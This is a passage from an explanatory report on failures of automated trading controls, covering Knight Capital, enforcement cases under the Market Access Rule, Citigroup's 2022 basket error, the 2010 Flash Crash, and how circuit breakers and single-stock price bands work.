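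Weak software practice was probably the main cause. Knight left unused code where live orders could still trigger it, changed part of that code without testing it, reused an old flag for a new purpose and did not check the installation. Each decision might have been harmless without the others. The speed of trading made the loss much larger, and the missing threshold allowed it to keep growing.

### Could a better organisation have prevented it?

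The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in some technical systems, however well people manage them. The parts of these systems interact in unexpected ways that are hard to understand at the time. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one part affects the next so quickly that people have little chance to step in. Perrow called these accidents "normal accidents" and thought that safety devices could make them more likely by adding complexity. Other researchers study "high-reliability organisations", such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which do dangerous work for years with few accidents. These researchers credit habits such as reporting small faults, refusing to accept easy explanations and letting the people with the most expertise take charge in a crisis.

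*Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) applies both ideas to financial markets. It draws on 189 interviews with people in the industry and on visits to Tyler Capital, a London trading firm with about 50 staff. Min and Borch conclude that automated markets have both of Perrow's features, but that careful firms can still prevent many failures or limit the harm.

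Tyler's response to a cable failure shows the kind of care they mean. In February 2017 a ship's anchor cut both of the high-speed transatlantic cables that the firm used to monitor its trading in Chicago. The trading program ran on a computer in Chicago and was still working normally, and staff had a slower way to monitor it. The head of trading decided that this was not good enough and used the kill switch to stop all trading. After the cables came back, staff checked every order and reviewed how they had handled the incident. Knight's staff, by contrast, left a system connected when they could see it building up a large position they did not understand.

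Tyler may not be typical. Min and Borch acknowledge that it had probably gone further than most firms in managing risk and wanted to be seen as a leader in it. Firms like Tyler often trade their owners' money, which gives the owners a strong reason to be careful. Min and Borch compared what employees told them with internal documents and their own observations, but one well-run firm is not enough evidence to judge how many others could do the same.

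Parts of Knight's failure look like a normal accident. An old function, a moved counter and a reused flag combined in a way nobody had foreseen, and a standard repair spread the fault to more servers. Expecting any firm to remove every such fault is unrealistic. The software safety expert Nancy Leveson, whom Kitchen Soap cites, told an SEC meeting that NASA had spent $100 million a year maintaining the space shuttle's software and that reviewers still found worrying gaps.

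Perrow's theory explains the $460 million loss much less convincingly. He argued that accidents can defeat good safeguards, but Knight lacked several basic ones. Knight probably couldn't have avoided router faults forever, but it could have prevented a loss large enough to threaten the firm.

But good habits alone might not have prevented it. Tyler's staff took almost 30 minutes to use the kill switch, and at Knight's average rate a delay that long would have cost about $307 million. Min and Borch expect that most firms would react much faster if the trading itself had gone wrong. They still conclude that careful organisations need automatic controls, because even a quick human response is slow compared with a trading program.

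## Enforcement and later failures of control

Knight had no automatic limit on how much its router could trade. Most of the brokers that regulators penalised afterwards had limits or automatic blocks, but had set them too loosely or let staff raise or dismiss them. The largest penalty under the Market Access Rule up to September 2016 was Merrill Lynch's $12.5 million, just above Knight's $12 million, according to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016). Exchanges can also punish their members for breaking the rule, as in the last case in the table, which comes from FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations*.

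| Settled | Firm | What went wrong | Weak or missing control | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| December 2014 | Morgan Stanley | A customer's trader ordered about $525 million of Apple shares as part of a fraud | Staff raised the customer's limit without adequate checks | $4 million |
| June 2015 | Goldman Sachs | About 16,000 mispriced options orders reached exchanges | Price checks were too loose before the opening, and staff lifted automatic blocks | $7 million |
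| September 2015 | Latour Trading | About 12.6 million orders broke the rules that protect better prices on other exchanges | Latour did not have exclusive control of its checks | $5 million, plus repaid gains |
| September 2016 | Merrill Lynch | Erroneous orders disrupted the market at least 15 times | Limits on order size were too high to work | $12.5 million |
| 2026 | TD Securities (USA) | Controls could have let erroneous orders through | The volume limit was too high, and nobody reviewed overrides | $85,000 |

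The SEC's 2016 list of cases also includes a $2.44 million penalty for Wedbush, another broker.

### Limits that did not limit

Morgan Stanley allowed one of its customers, Rochdale Securities, to trade up to $200 million a day. On 25 October 2012, a trader at Rochdale sent a stream of orders for Apple shares that far exceeded this limit. To let them through, Morgan Stanley's staff raised the limit to $500 million and later to $750 million. The trader had deliberately turned a customer's order for 1,625 shares into one for 1,625,000 (SEC, 2014). The trader planned to keep the profit if Apple's price rose and to call the order a mistake if it fell. The price fell, and Rochdale lost $5.3 million. It no longer had enough capital to trade and closed the following year.

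Under the rule, the staff should have considered whether each increase was appropriate, but Morgan Stanley's written procedures gave them no reasonable guidance on how to decide.

Merrill Lynch set its order limits too high to be effective. For one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, it allowed a single order of 5 million shares, about three months of normal trading. Some strategies had a limit of 25 million shares per order, which Merrill Lynch cut to 50,000 after the SEC began to investigate. Since it could cut the limit by a factor of 500, it probably never needed the higher one. Its erroneous orders sent the prices of Anadarko Petroleum and Qualys down by 99% in spring 2013, though prices in such episodes recovered within seconds. The disruptions began in late 2012, within months of Knight's near-collapse, and continued until mid-2014, after the SEC had penalised Knight. Markets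 Media's *Exchanges Collectively Fine Merrill Lynch $3 Million* reported that a group of exchanges fined the firm separately over its order-size limits.

Latour, a high-frequency trading firm with no customers, got into trouble over who controlled its software. Rule 611 bans trading at a worse price than another exchange displays, but it makes an exception for "intermarket sweep orders". The sender of such an order must simultaneously send other orders to take the better prices elsewhere. The SEC's *In the Matter of Latour Trading LLC* (2015) attributes most of Latour's faulty orders to a change in code that it shared with other trading teams at its parent company, Tower Research. In 2011 a developer at Tower removed some instructions that seemed inefficient, which caused some of Latour's orders to lose the name of the exchange they were meant for.

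The shared code also applied Latour's financial limits, and only Tower's engineers could edit it. They told Latour about a change if they thought it would affect the firm, and this one looked routine. Latour could not have the "direct and exclusive control" that the Market Access Rule requires while it depended on another company's engineers to recognise which changes mattered. In the first two years, the faulty orders made up only about 0.16% of the orders Latour sent, and it had no adequate surveillance to find them. Latour also profited from these orders, and the SEC (2015) announced that it had to give up nearly $2.8 million in trading profits and exchange rebates, with interest, in addition to the penalty.

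### Goldman's one-dollar options

Goldman Sachs's error came on 20 August 2013, just over a year after Knight's. It involved options, which give the holder the right to buy or sell shares at a fixed price. A Goldman system compared customers' options orders with trades the firm itself was willing to make. Goldman's side of these trades was supposed to stay inside the system unless it matched a customer's order, according to SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*.

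That morning, after Goldman had introduced new software, a configuration error turned these conditional offers into live orders and priced each one at $1, whatever the option was worth. In less than an hour, Goldman sent about 16,000 of these orders to the exchanges, mostly before regular trading began. Staff started cancelling them before the opening but did not finish in time. Within minutes of the opening, about 1.5 million contracts had traded, covering 150 million shares.

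Two controls could have stopped many of the orders. The first was a price check, which Goldman had made much looser before the opening than during regular hours. The SEC (2015) found that a check similar to the regular one would have caught thousands of the $1 orders. The second was a block that shut off outgoing options messages when they exceeded a certain rate. It worked, but an employee lifted it several times, and according to SEC Actions, staff kept lifting it until two minutes after the opening. The people responsible had not fully understood Goldman's policy on when to lift a block. Someone in that position may see only that a control is holding up orders, and may struggle to tell a fault from a busy morning.

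Goldman could have lost $500 million, about as much as Knight did, but it lost $38 million, as The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015) reported. The loss was smaller because the options exchanges cancelled many of the trades or adjusted their prices under their rules on clear errors. Knight had asked for similar relief and mostly failed to get it. Goldman probably had the easier case, since an arbitrary price of $1 can be far from an option's value, while a typical Knight trade was close to the market price at the time.

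The SEC also found a fault that played no part in the error but closely resembled Knight's. Goldman calculated its use of its capital threshold only every 30 minutes, and had no automatic way to stop orders if it exceeded the threshold. A firm whose positions grew at the average rate of Knight's unwanted ones could add more than $4.4 billion of exposure between calculations. Goldman had also left some business units out of the calculation for several months.

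### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

British regulators penalised Citigroup under UK rules, so its case says nothing about compliance with the Market Access Rule. It is still the best-documented example of how an order can pass through many controls, because the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) follows it almost minute by minute. (The FCA is the Financial Conduct Authority, which obtained the data behind the London race study.)

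On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London broker-dealer wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares to hedge a client's trade. The order-entry screen had one box for the basket's value and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the second box. Since each unit was worth over $7,600, this created orders to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

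The trader did check the total, in a field that should have shown the basket's value. The price feed for that field was unavailable, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000. This was the figure the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the true value, but the trader did not look at them.

A pop-up window then showed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some concerned hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, but most concerned soft blocks, which a trader could override all at once with a single button. The trader clicked it without reading the list. The trader then clicked "OK" in a last window that gave the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times what the trader intended.

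The orders went to an algorithm that would have spread the sales over the rest of the day. Other controls suspended many of them once they had begun to trade:

| Point in the order's path | Value |
|---|---:|
| What the trader meant to sell | $58 million |
| Basket the trader created | $444 billion |
| Left after hard blocks at order entry | $196 billion |
| Accepted by the algorithm | $189 billion |
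| Not suspended, and still unsold when the trader cancelled | $24.6 billion |
| Sold | $1.4 billion |

Citigroup's controls, the slow pace of the algorithm and the trader's cancellation kept more than 99% of the basket out of the market. The firm still sold, in about 14 minutes, about 24 times as much as the trader had intended. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

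A hard limit on the value of the whole basket would have prevented all of this. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, but nobody had extended it to London, which had only a soft limit of $100 million on baskets. The error triggered the soft limit's warning, but the warning did not show the basket's value because of the missing price data. The hard limit on each stock was $2 billion, about 12,000 times the average order the trader had intended to place in that basket, which was about $166,000. After the error, Citigroup cut the per-stock limit to $250 million.

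The New York limit was also generous: in May 2022 it was $4 billion, almost 70 times the intended sale. It would still have stopped the $444 billion basket immediately. As with Knight's router, even a generous limit would have been enough if it had applied to the right total.

Another control suspended trading in a stock once its price moved by a set percentage. Citigroup raised that threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and did not review it again until after the error. The FCA concluded that a 5% threshold would have suspended more of the orders.

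Human monitoring worked no better. The team that normally watched such orders was on leave and had handed over to another desk, which took no action on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. Staff on that desk were phoning colleagues and reading news services to find out why the market had fallen. A second monitoring team's software filtered out nearly all the alerts, and the team sent an e-mail 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders. The trader had found the mistake alone, on a separate risk screen.

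### Four years of warnings

Citigroup knew that its soft blocks were weak. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large banks and investment firms, describes the warnings the firm received. The PRA repeatedly criticised the firm's controls from 2018 on. In August 2020 Citigroup's own auditors reported that nobody in the region checked whether traders had good reason to override soft blocks, including those in the system that the trader later used. The auditors warned that erroneous orders could get through and disrupt the market. That same month the PRA wrote to firms about the importance of automatic blocks on large trades.

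Citigroup also had smaller failures. Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders in another part of the business changed a limit about 985 times without the required approval, and 31 of those changes increased it. In May 2021 an order router sent an exchange about 600 orders a second for one stock. It had generated 1,066,493 child orders by the time staff stopped it, which at that rate must have taken about half an hour. Citigroup had asked its engineers to switch off a check that duplicated one elsewhere, and a software bug had switched off the control against duplicate orders as well. Knight's counter had also broken when engineers changed something next to it. The exchange noticed the problem before Citigroup's monitoring staff did, because the disabled control could no longer send alerts.

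By May 2022, Citigroup had fixed a significant majority of the problems its auditors and compliance staff had identified, and the PRA acknowledged considerable progress in some areas. But the firm did not fix the basket limit in time. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30% discount for settling.

### What FINRA's examiners keep finding

Enforcement cases cover firms that got into trouble, but FINRA also examines firms routinely and publishes summaries of the weaknesses it finds. Its 2026 findings include firms that set limits unreasonable for their business or could not show why they chose a particular limit. Some firms exempted whole types of orders, such as those meant for the closing auction, from their price checks. Others relied on software from a vendor or an exchange without understanding how it worked, or let the exchange choose their limits.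 Some could not produce a record of which systems and limits their annual review covered.

Much of this was in the earlier summaries:

| Finding | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Unreasonable capital thresholds for trading desks or credit limits for customers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Poor control of changes to limits during the day | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reliance on vendors' tools without adequate checks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
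| Certain order types excluded from checks on errors | – | Yes | Yes |
| Annual review not documented | – | Yes | Yes |
| Separate control systems not considered together | – | – | Yes |
| No review after trading for possible manipulation | – | – | Yes |

In 2022 FINRA added that some firms using an outside venue's controls did not know what their own limits were.

These lists show that some brokers still get basic parts of the rule wrong more than a decade after it took effect, but FINRA does not say how many firms it examined or found at fault. The firms behind a finding in 2026 may be different from those in 2022. A longer list does not necessarily mean that controls have become worse, since examiners may have begun to check more things. Much of the wording is nearly identical in 2024 and 2026, which suggests that FINRA updates one list instead of writing a new account of each year's examinations.

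The 2026 exchange case is better evidence of repeated failures within one firm. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures* does not name the broker, but the fine and the details match the TD Securities case. The broker's volume control blocked only orders that exceeded 500% of the stock's average daily trading volume, a limit it later cut to 30%. It did not review traders' overrides of soft blocks or keep proper records of them. Its predecessor, Cowen, settled with four self-regulatory organizations over the same two faults in September 2023 and told them it had fixed the problems or was fixing them. The exchange found that it had not fixed them and treated this as an aggravating factor. FX News Group, however, reports that neither firm had a relevant disciplinary history, which conflicts with FindKnowDo's account.

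The exchange fined the firm $85,000, or $225,000 including a similar matter. A fine of that size seems unlikely to change the behaviour of a large broker-dealer, though lawyers and repairs may well have cost the firm more.

### Can liability deter errors?

Yadav (2016), in *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets*, argues that even heavier penalties would be a poor deterrent. Securities law punishes some conduct only if it was intentional, some if it was careless and some regardless of fault. All three standards assume that a trader can compare the cost of avoiding harm with the cost of being punished for it. Yadav thinks that algorithms disrupt this comparison because people must program them before trading begins. Programmers have to guess how the market and other traders will behave, so some error is inevitable. A firm could use only very simple programs, but these would make little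 money. More sophisticated programs can handle more situations but can also misread them in more ways.

Yadav also worries that errors spread. Prices on different exchanges are closely linked, and many firms' programs react to the same information in similar ways, so a small mistake can do harm far beyond the firm that made it. This makes it hard to establish who caused the harm. After US prosecutors charged a lone British trader, Navinder Sarao, in 2015 over his role in the Flash Crash, commentators still disagreed about whether someone so small could have caused it. The possible damage can also exceed everything a firm owns, in which case a larger fine gives the firm no further reason to be careful.

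One reply is that firms have a strong reason to avoid errors even without fines, because they bear much of the loss themselves and an error can ruin a firm in 45 minutes. Knight's loss was about 38 times its penalty, and Goldman's was more than five times its penalty. Citigroup is an exception, because its fines of £61.6 million exceeded its loss of $48 million.

The reply that fear of losses will keep firms careful works best for errors like Knight's, in which the firm makes bad trades with its own money and has to keep them. It works less well for the other cases. Goldman escaped most of its possible loss because the exchanges cancelled or repriced trades, which took gains away from the firms on the other side. Merrill Lynch's orders briefly drove the prices of other companies' shares down to almost nothing. Latour made money from its faulty orders, so it had no losses to alert it to the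 problem. Merrill Lynch's disruptions also continued for well over a year after brokers had seen what happened to Knight, so fear of a similar loss was not enough to prevent them.

Yadav's claim that errors are unavoidable is convincing about the original mistakes, since people will always mistype numbers and some software updates will always go wrong. But the outcomes in the cases above depended on what happened after the mistake, and the firms had plenty of control over that. They could, for example, limit the value of a basket without forecasting the market. The Market Access Rule partly avoids Yadav's problem because it allows a regulator to penalise a missing or useless control without proving what damage it caused, as the exchange did with TD Securities. However, "reasonably designed" is still a standard of care, and in most of these cases regulators applied it only after something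 had gone wrong.

### Has the rule reduced errors?

The study of unfiltered access and liquidity measured trading costs, not mistakes. A direct test of whether the rule reduced mistakes would compare the number of erroneous orders before and after the rule, or between firms that had to change their controls and firms that already complied. The number of trades that exchanges cancelled as clear errors is an imperfect measure, because the SEC tightened the cancellation rules after the Flash Crash. A fall in cancellations could therefore reflect stricter rules rather than fewer mistakes.

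Few brokers have since suffered a loss like Knight's, but this is weak evidence that the rule works, because losses on that scale are rare with or without a rule. If they happened at random, once a decade on average, there would be about a 37% chance of a decade without any, even if the rule had no effect. Other changes in the same period may also have helped prevent such losses. Exchanges introduced new trading halts for individual stocks, and Knight's losses gave every broker a reason to check its own systems, whatever the law required.

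The number of enforcement cases is no better a guide. FINRA reported 431 disciplinary actions of all kinds in 2025, down 22% from the year before, according to an analysis by the law firm Eversheds Sutherland (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). The drop may mean that brokers behaved better or that FINRA opened fewer cases. Cases also arrive late. Almost two years passed between Goldman's error and its settlement, and just over two between Citigroup's error and its fines.

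These failures do not prove that the rule achieves nothing, because orders that a control blocks usually leave no public trace. In one case under similar UK requirements, Citigroup's hard blocks stopped $248 billion of orders, and the public knows about them only because other orders got through. Brokers' records of blocked orders would be far better evidence than the list of famous failures, if someone could separate the mistakes from sound orders that happened to exceed a limit.

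## Crashes caused by interacting programs, and trading halts

Knight, Goldman Sachs and Citigroup each sent orders that nobody at the firm wanted, and a check inside the firm could have stopped them. A market can also crash when every program works as its designers intended, and a firm that checks its own orders may then find nothing wrong with them. Suppose one program keeps its sales at a fixed percentage of the market's trading volume, a second sells whenever its holdings grow too large, and a third stops buying when prices move too fast. Each rule is reasonable, but the second program's sales add to the volume, which makes the first sell faster, and as prices fall the third stops buying.

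The best-studied example is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. Investigators and economists broadly agree on the order of events but not on the causes.

### From 2:32 to 3:08 p.m.

Staff of the SEC and of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, published a joint account that autumn. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes it at length, starting with its description of a nervous market in which buyers were already scarce. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini futures in Chicago, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time".

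Over the previous three days, an average of about 5,900 contracts had traded each minute. At that rate the program would have sold about 530 a minute and needed more than two hours to finish. Instead it sold about 35,000 in the first 13 and a half minutes, or 2,600 a minute. According to the joint report, the same company had once taken over five hours to sell as many contracts as the full order, using a mix of manual trading and programs that took account of price and time.

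High-frequency traders and arbitrageurs bought many of the first contracts. The arbitrageurs sold shares or the SPY fund at the same time, which spread the selling from Chicago to the stock market. The high-frequency traders then resold contracts, often to one another. According to the joint report, in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 they traded over 27,000 contracts and added only about 200 to their holdings. The fund company's program counted this trading as volume and sold faster.

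A simple model shows how strong this feedback can be. Let *B* be the volume from everyone else's business in a minute, and let *m* be the number of times that each contract the program sells changes hands. If the program sells 9% of total volume *V*, then *V* = *B* + 0.09 × *m* × *V*, which gives:

*V* = *B* / (1 − 0.09*m*)

With *B* at 5,900, the program sells about 580 contracts a minute if each contract changes hands once, and about 2,800 if each changes hands nine times. If each changes hands more than 11 times, volume has no stable level and keeps growing. In the real market, frightened investors also added to the volume, but the model shows why a volume target does a poor job of limiting sales in a panic.

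By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, under 1% of the number that morning. At that point a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused trading for five seconds. The safeguard pauses the market when a chain of stop orders, which become active once the price reaches a set level, would push the price too far. For the E-mini, the limit was 6 index points, or about 0.6%. During the pause, traders could enter, change and cancel orders but not trade. The exchange then reopened with an auction, and prices began to rise.

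Many shares then fell further. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), the joint report described the episode as two liquidity crises, one in the index and one in individual stocks. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. *The Flash Crash* by Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), a separate study from Kirilenko's, reports that Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent within minutes and that Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000 a share. Some of these prices were placeholders that market makers had posted without expecting anyone to trade at them.

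Uncoordinated pauses may have contributed. CME Group points out that the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Accenture at 2:46:10, and that orders then went to other venues with fewer buyers. Accenture's shares fell to one cent on those venues less than two minutes later. CME had an interest in drawing attention away from its own market, where the crash began, but the sequence of events supports its point.

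By 3:08 most prices were back near their earlier levels, but some individual investors' stop orders had already sold their shares near the bottom. The SEC told Congress that the event had also undermined confidence in the markets.

### Sixteen very active accounts

Kirilenko and colleagues obtained records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including the accounts on both sides. The E-mini trades on only one exchange, so no trades were missing. The records covered more than 15,000 accounts but did not include orders that failed to trade.

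No official list of high-frequency traders existed, so the researchers classified accounts by their behaviour on the three days before the crash. An account counted as an intermediary if it met three tests:

- It traded at least 10 contracts on one of those days.
- Its position at the end of the day averaged no more than 5% of its daily volume.
- Its position during the day typically stayed within 0.5% of its daily volume from where it ended.

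The study classed the 16 most active intermediaries as High Frequency Traders and the rest as Market Makers. It classed an account as a Fundamental Buyer or Fundamental Seller if the account traded at least 10 contracts and ended the day with a net position of at least 15% of its trading volume. These accounts probably belonged to institutions investing for longer periods.

The High Frequency Traders accounted for 34% of volume before the crash and 29% on the day itself. But together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the Market Makers never held more than 1,500. During the fall, Fundamental Sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than Fundamental Buyers bought. The High Frequency Traders and Market Makers could not absorb the excess, and most of it was bought by other traders, who were probably selling shares against the futures.

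The researchers then tested whether the fast traders had behaved unusually. For every second, they related the change in each group's holdings to the price changes in that second and the 20 before it. This relationship shifted for the Market Makers during the crash, but it did not change significantly for the High Frequency Traders as prices fell. The High Frequency Traders' programs apparently behaved on 6 May as they did every day, so the crash is a good example of harm that occurred without a malfunction.

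High-frequency traders' usual behaviour also resembled latency arbitrage, in that they tended to buy just before the price rose. They normally accounted for about 34% of the buying that took existing offers, but their share was 58% in the last 100 contracts before the best offer rose and 15% in the first 100 afterwards.

High-frequency traders may still have done harm. Shortly before the pause, they sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively as prices fell considerably further. Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011), in *The Flash Crash*, a draft of the same study, concluded that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but that their response had made it worse. The final version puts more weight on the finding that their trading pattern did not change. Both findings can be true, because a program can make a crash worse by trading as it always does. The test is limited because the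 fall lasted only about 800 seconds and the data would not show a firm withdrawing its quotes.

### How much blame belongs to the seller?

The joint report did not name the fund company, but the press identified it as Waddell & Reed. According to CNNMoney, the company said it was one of possibly 250 traders.

Kyle and Obizhaeva (2023), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, calculated how far a sale of that size should have moved prices. They fitted their formula to about 400,000 large orders in US shares, and it adjusts for how much faster trading proceeds in a busy market than in the market for a single stock. It predicts a fall of 0.61%, but prices fell 5.12%, so the size of the sale explains about an eighth of the drop. They suggest that the unusual speed of the selling may have magnified its effect. The formula does not account for speed or for how fragile the market was that day.

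Another explanation is that arbitrage between venues broke down. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in a study also called *The Flash Crash*, found signs of this. Yueshen explains in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that prices on different venues drifted apart before the crash, and that the stocks whose prices diverged first were the first to fall. Without arbitrageurs, a seller in Chicago could reach only the buyers in Chicago. At the widest point, the E-mini was more than 1% cheaper than SPY, though both track the same index.

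On this view the fund company was also a victim. Menkveld and Yueshen estimate from its trading records that it lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million by selling too cheaply. The records also showed that half its orders were market orders, contrary to the argument by Nanex, a market data firm, that the company only posted offers and waited for buyers. Yueshen suggests that a measure of price gaps between venues might give investors three to ten minutes' warning of a crash. However, a warning that made everyone stop buying at once could cause the crash.

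Aldrich and colleagues found that data from the whole order book were consistent with the joint report's explanation. In their simulation, a large sale when traders were already nervous was enough to cause a crash. They also found that reports of SPY trades began to arrive late as the crash started. Prices recovered soon after the delay reached 90 seconds and the system began to label those reports as late. Traders may have stopped quoting because they distrusted the data, or the heavy trading may have caused the delay. Aldrich and colleagues therefore doubt that the five-second pause alone caused the recovery, though it may have been necessary.

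### Was it manipulation?

Navinder Sarao faced criminal and civil charges for "spoofing", which means placing orders to mislead other traders with no intention of trading (farmdoc daily, 2015). He had placed large offers in the E-mini well above the market price, which made it look as if many people wanted to sell. Terrence Hendershott gave evidence for the government that such imbalances could affect prices.

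Aldrich and colleagues tested this and found that offers so far from the market price had almost no relationship with later price changes. They think it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash, and say that nobody could have predicted it from his trading. They cannot rule out that some programs withdrew from the market in response to those distant offers. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, but his plea did not establish what effect his trading had.

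The evidence that the large sale contributed to the crash is stronger than the evidence that Sarao's trading did, but neither explains the depth of the crash without the other programs in the market. The fund company could have limited the damage by giving its program a minimum price. The Market Access Rule would not have required one, because the rule doesn't cover futures and the company intended to sell.

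### Circuit breakers for the whole market

A circuit breaker is a market-level rule that pauses or limits trading after a large price move. The United States already had one in 2010, based on the Dow Jones Industrial Average, but a 10% fall did not halt trading if it came after 2:30 p.m. At 2:45 p.m., only a fall of at least 20% could have triggered a halt.

Since 2013 the thresholds have been lower and have used the S&P 500, measured from the previous day's close:

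| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | Halt for the rest of the day | Halt for the rest of the day |

The halt covers all US stock exchanges, and the futures market stops too, so orders cannot move elsewhere as orders for Accenture shares did. The S&P 500 was more than 8% down at its lowest point on 6 May 2010, so today's 7% threshold would have stopped trading. That threshold halted the market four times in March 2020, when the pandemic, not a fault in trading, caused the falls.

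### Price bands for single stocks

An index can be calm while one stock collapses. The "limit up-limit down" system, which the exchanges introduced in 2013, therefore sets a price band for each stock and prevents trades outside it. The band is centred on a reference price, normally the average price of trades over the previous five minutes:

| Reference price | Large stocks and some funds | Other stocks |
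|---|---:|---:|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less | 75% or $0.15, whichever is less |

Some bands double in the last 25 minutes of the day, when trading is heavy.

Take a large stock whose trades have averaged $40, roughly Accenture's price before it fell:

1. The band runs from $38 to $42, so nobody can sell at one cent, or at $37.99.
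2. If the best offer drops to $38, the stock enters a "limit state". Buyers have 15 seconds to take the shares on offer at that price.
3. If they do not, the exchange that lists the stock pauses trading everywhere for five minutes and then reopens it with an auction.

The band also moves with the five-minute average. If the average falls to $39.20, the new band runs from $37.24 to $41.16. Changes of less than 1% don't move the band, so an average of $39.80 would leave the old one in place. A stock can therefore fall a long way without a pause if it falls slowly enough. The bands are meant to stop sudden gaps, and they don't measure what a stock is worth.

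### When the pauses did the damage

On 24 August 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese shares, many US investors tried to sell when the market opened. The S&P 500 fell by a little over 5%, not enough to trigger a market-wide halt. But SEC staff counted 1,278 trading pauses in 471 individual stocks and funds that day, and most of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds.

These funds hold baskets of shares. If a fund becomes cheaper than its basket, arbitrageurs can buy the fund and sell the shares, which brings the two prices together. That morning many shares on the New York Stock Exchange opened late, and trading in others was paused. Arbitrageurs could not tell what the baskets were worth or sell the shares in them, so they held back. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 fell by as much as 26%, about five times as far as the index.

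The bands then slowed the recovery. Suppose a fund's shares are worth $95 but panic selling has pushed the price down to $70. Under the 10% band that applied to large funds at the opening in 2015, nobody could pay more than $77. Sellers who know the true value refuse that price, so trading pauses. If the fund reopens at $77, the next limit is $84.70, and the one after that is $93.17. Nobody could pay $95 until after three pauses, which would take at least 15 minutes. Reopening auctions could set a price outside the old band, but they had their own limits, and some left large numbers of orders unfilled.

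Each pause also made funds that held the paused stock harder to value, which weakened the market for those funds. The exchanges later began keeping a stock paused until its listing exchange has held a reopening auction, and the auction's price range now widens if buyers and sellers cannot agree. They also stopped doubling the bands at the opening.

Without the bands, some investors would probably have sold at prices like Accenture's one cent, so the episode is not evidence that the market would have been better off without them. But a halt helps only if buyers can use the time to work out a sensible price, and on 24 August many lacked the information to do so.

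### Bands for a market that never closes

The limit up-limit down bands apply only during the regular trading day, from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m., but exchanges now want to trade shares around the clock. The clearinghouse for US shares expected to be ready in June 2026, but the treatment of circuit breakers was still unsettled in late May (Clancy, *Doubts linger over start date for 24-hour US stock trading*, 2026). The SEC called a meeting for 17 September on how to extend trading hours while protecting investors (Traders Magazine, *SEC Announces Roundtable on Preparations for 24-Hour Trading*, 2026).

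According to *Limit band risks stale prices in 24/7 markets, SEC warned* (Clancy, 2026), participants at that meeting warned that proposed price limits could leave stocks trading at unrealistic values. Suppose trades must stay within 20% of the last closing price. A stock closes at $100, and overnight the company announces bad news that makes it worth $70. Nobody may trade below $80, so the only buyers are people who have missed the news. Sellers queue at $80, and the displayed price is $10 too high.

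This problem has already occurred in futures trading. On 9 March 2020, S&P 500 futures reached their overnight limit of 5% and could not fall further until the New York market opened. The index then fell 7% within minutes and triggered a market-wide halt.

Trading without a price limit is also risky, because there are few orders in the book at night and one careless sale could push the price a long way. A band that follows recent trades would adapt better than one fixed to the previous close, but a small stock may go hours without a trade. A wider band would allow larger price moves, whether they came from news or from errors. As on 24 August, a program cannot easily distinguish a mistaken price from a correct one that has changed quickly.

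### Which control catches which failure

| Failure | Checks inside the firm | Price band on the stock | Market-wide halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistyped price (Mizuho, 2005) | A price check blocks the order | Prevents trades outside the band | No effect |
| Too many sensible orders (Knight, 2012) | A capital threshold stops them | Pauses only stocks that move far and fast | No effect |
| Large sale that the customer intends (Flash Crash) | Only a limit on price or speed would help | Slows the fall in shares, but does not cover futures | Stops trading after a 7% fall |
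| Fast traders reselling to one another as buyers leave (Flash Crash) | Each firm's orders look normal | Gives buyers in each stock time to return | Gives buyers in all markets time to return |
| Spoofing (Sarao) | Basic size and price checks may pass the orders | No effect unless prices move sharply | No effect unless the index falls 7% |
| Fund priced far below its shares (24 August 2015) | No effect | Blocks the worst prices but can delay the recovery | No effect, because the index fell too little |

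## Other rules adopted or abandoned after 2012

The Market Access Rule and circuit breakers apply to orders and prices. They barely address how firms write and test their software, or how regulators can find out what went wrong after a failure. Regulators in the United States and Europe worked on both problems after 2012, but the US regulators later abandoned several of their more ambitious plans.

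### Regulation SCI

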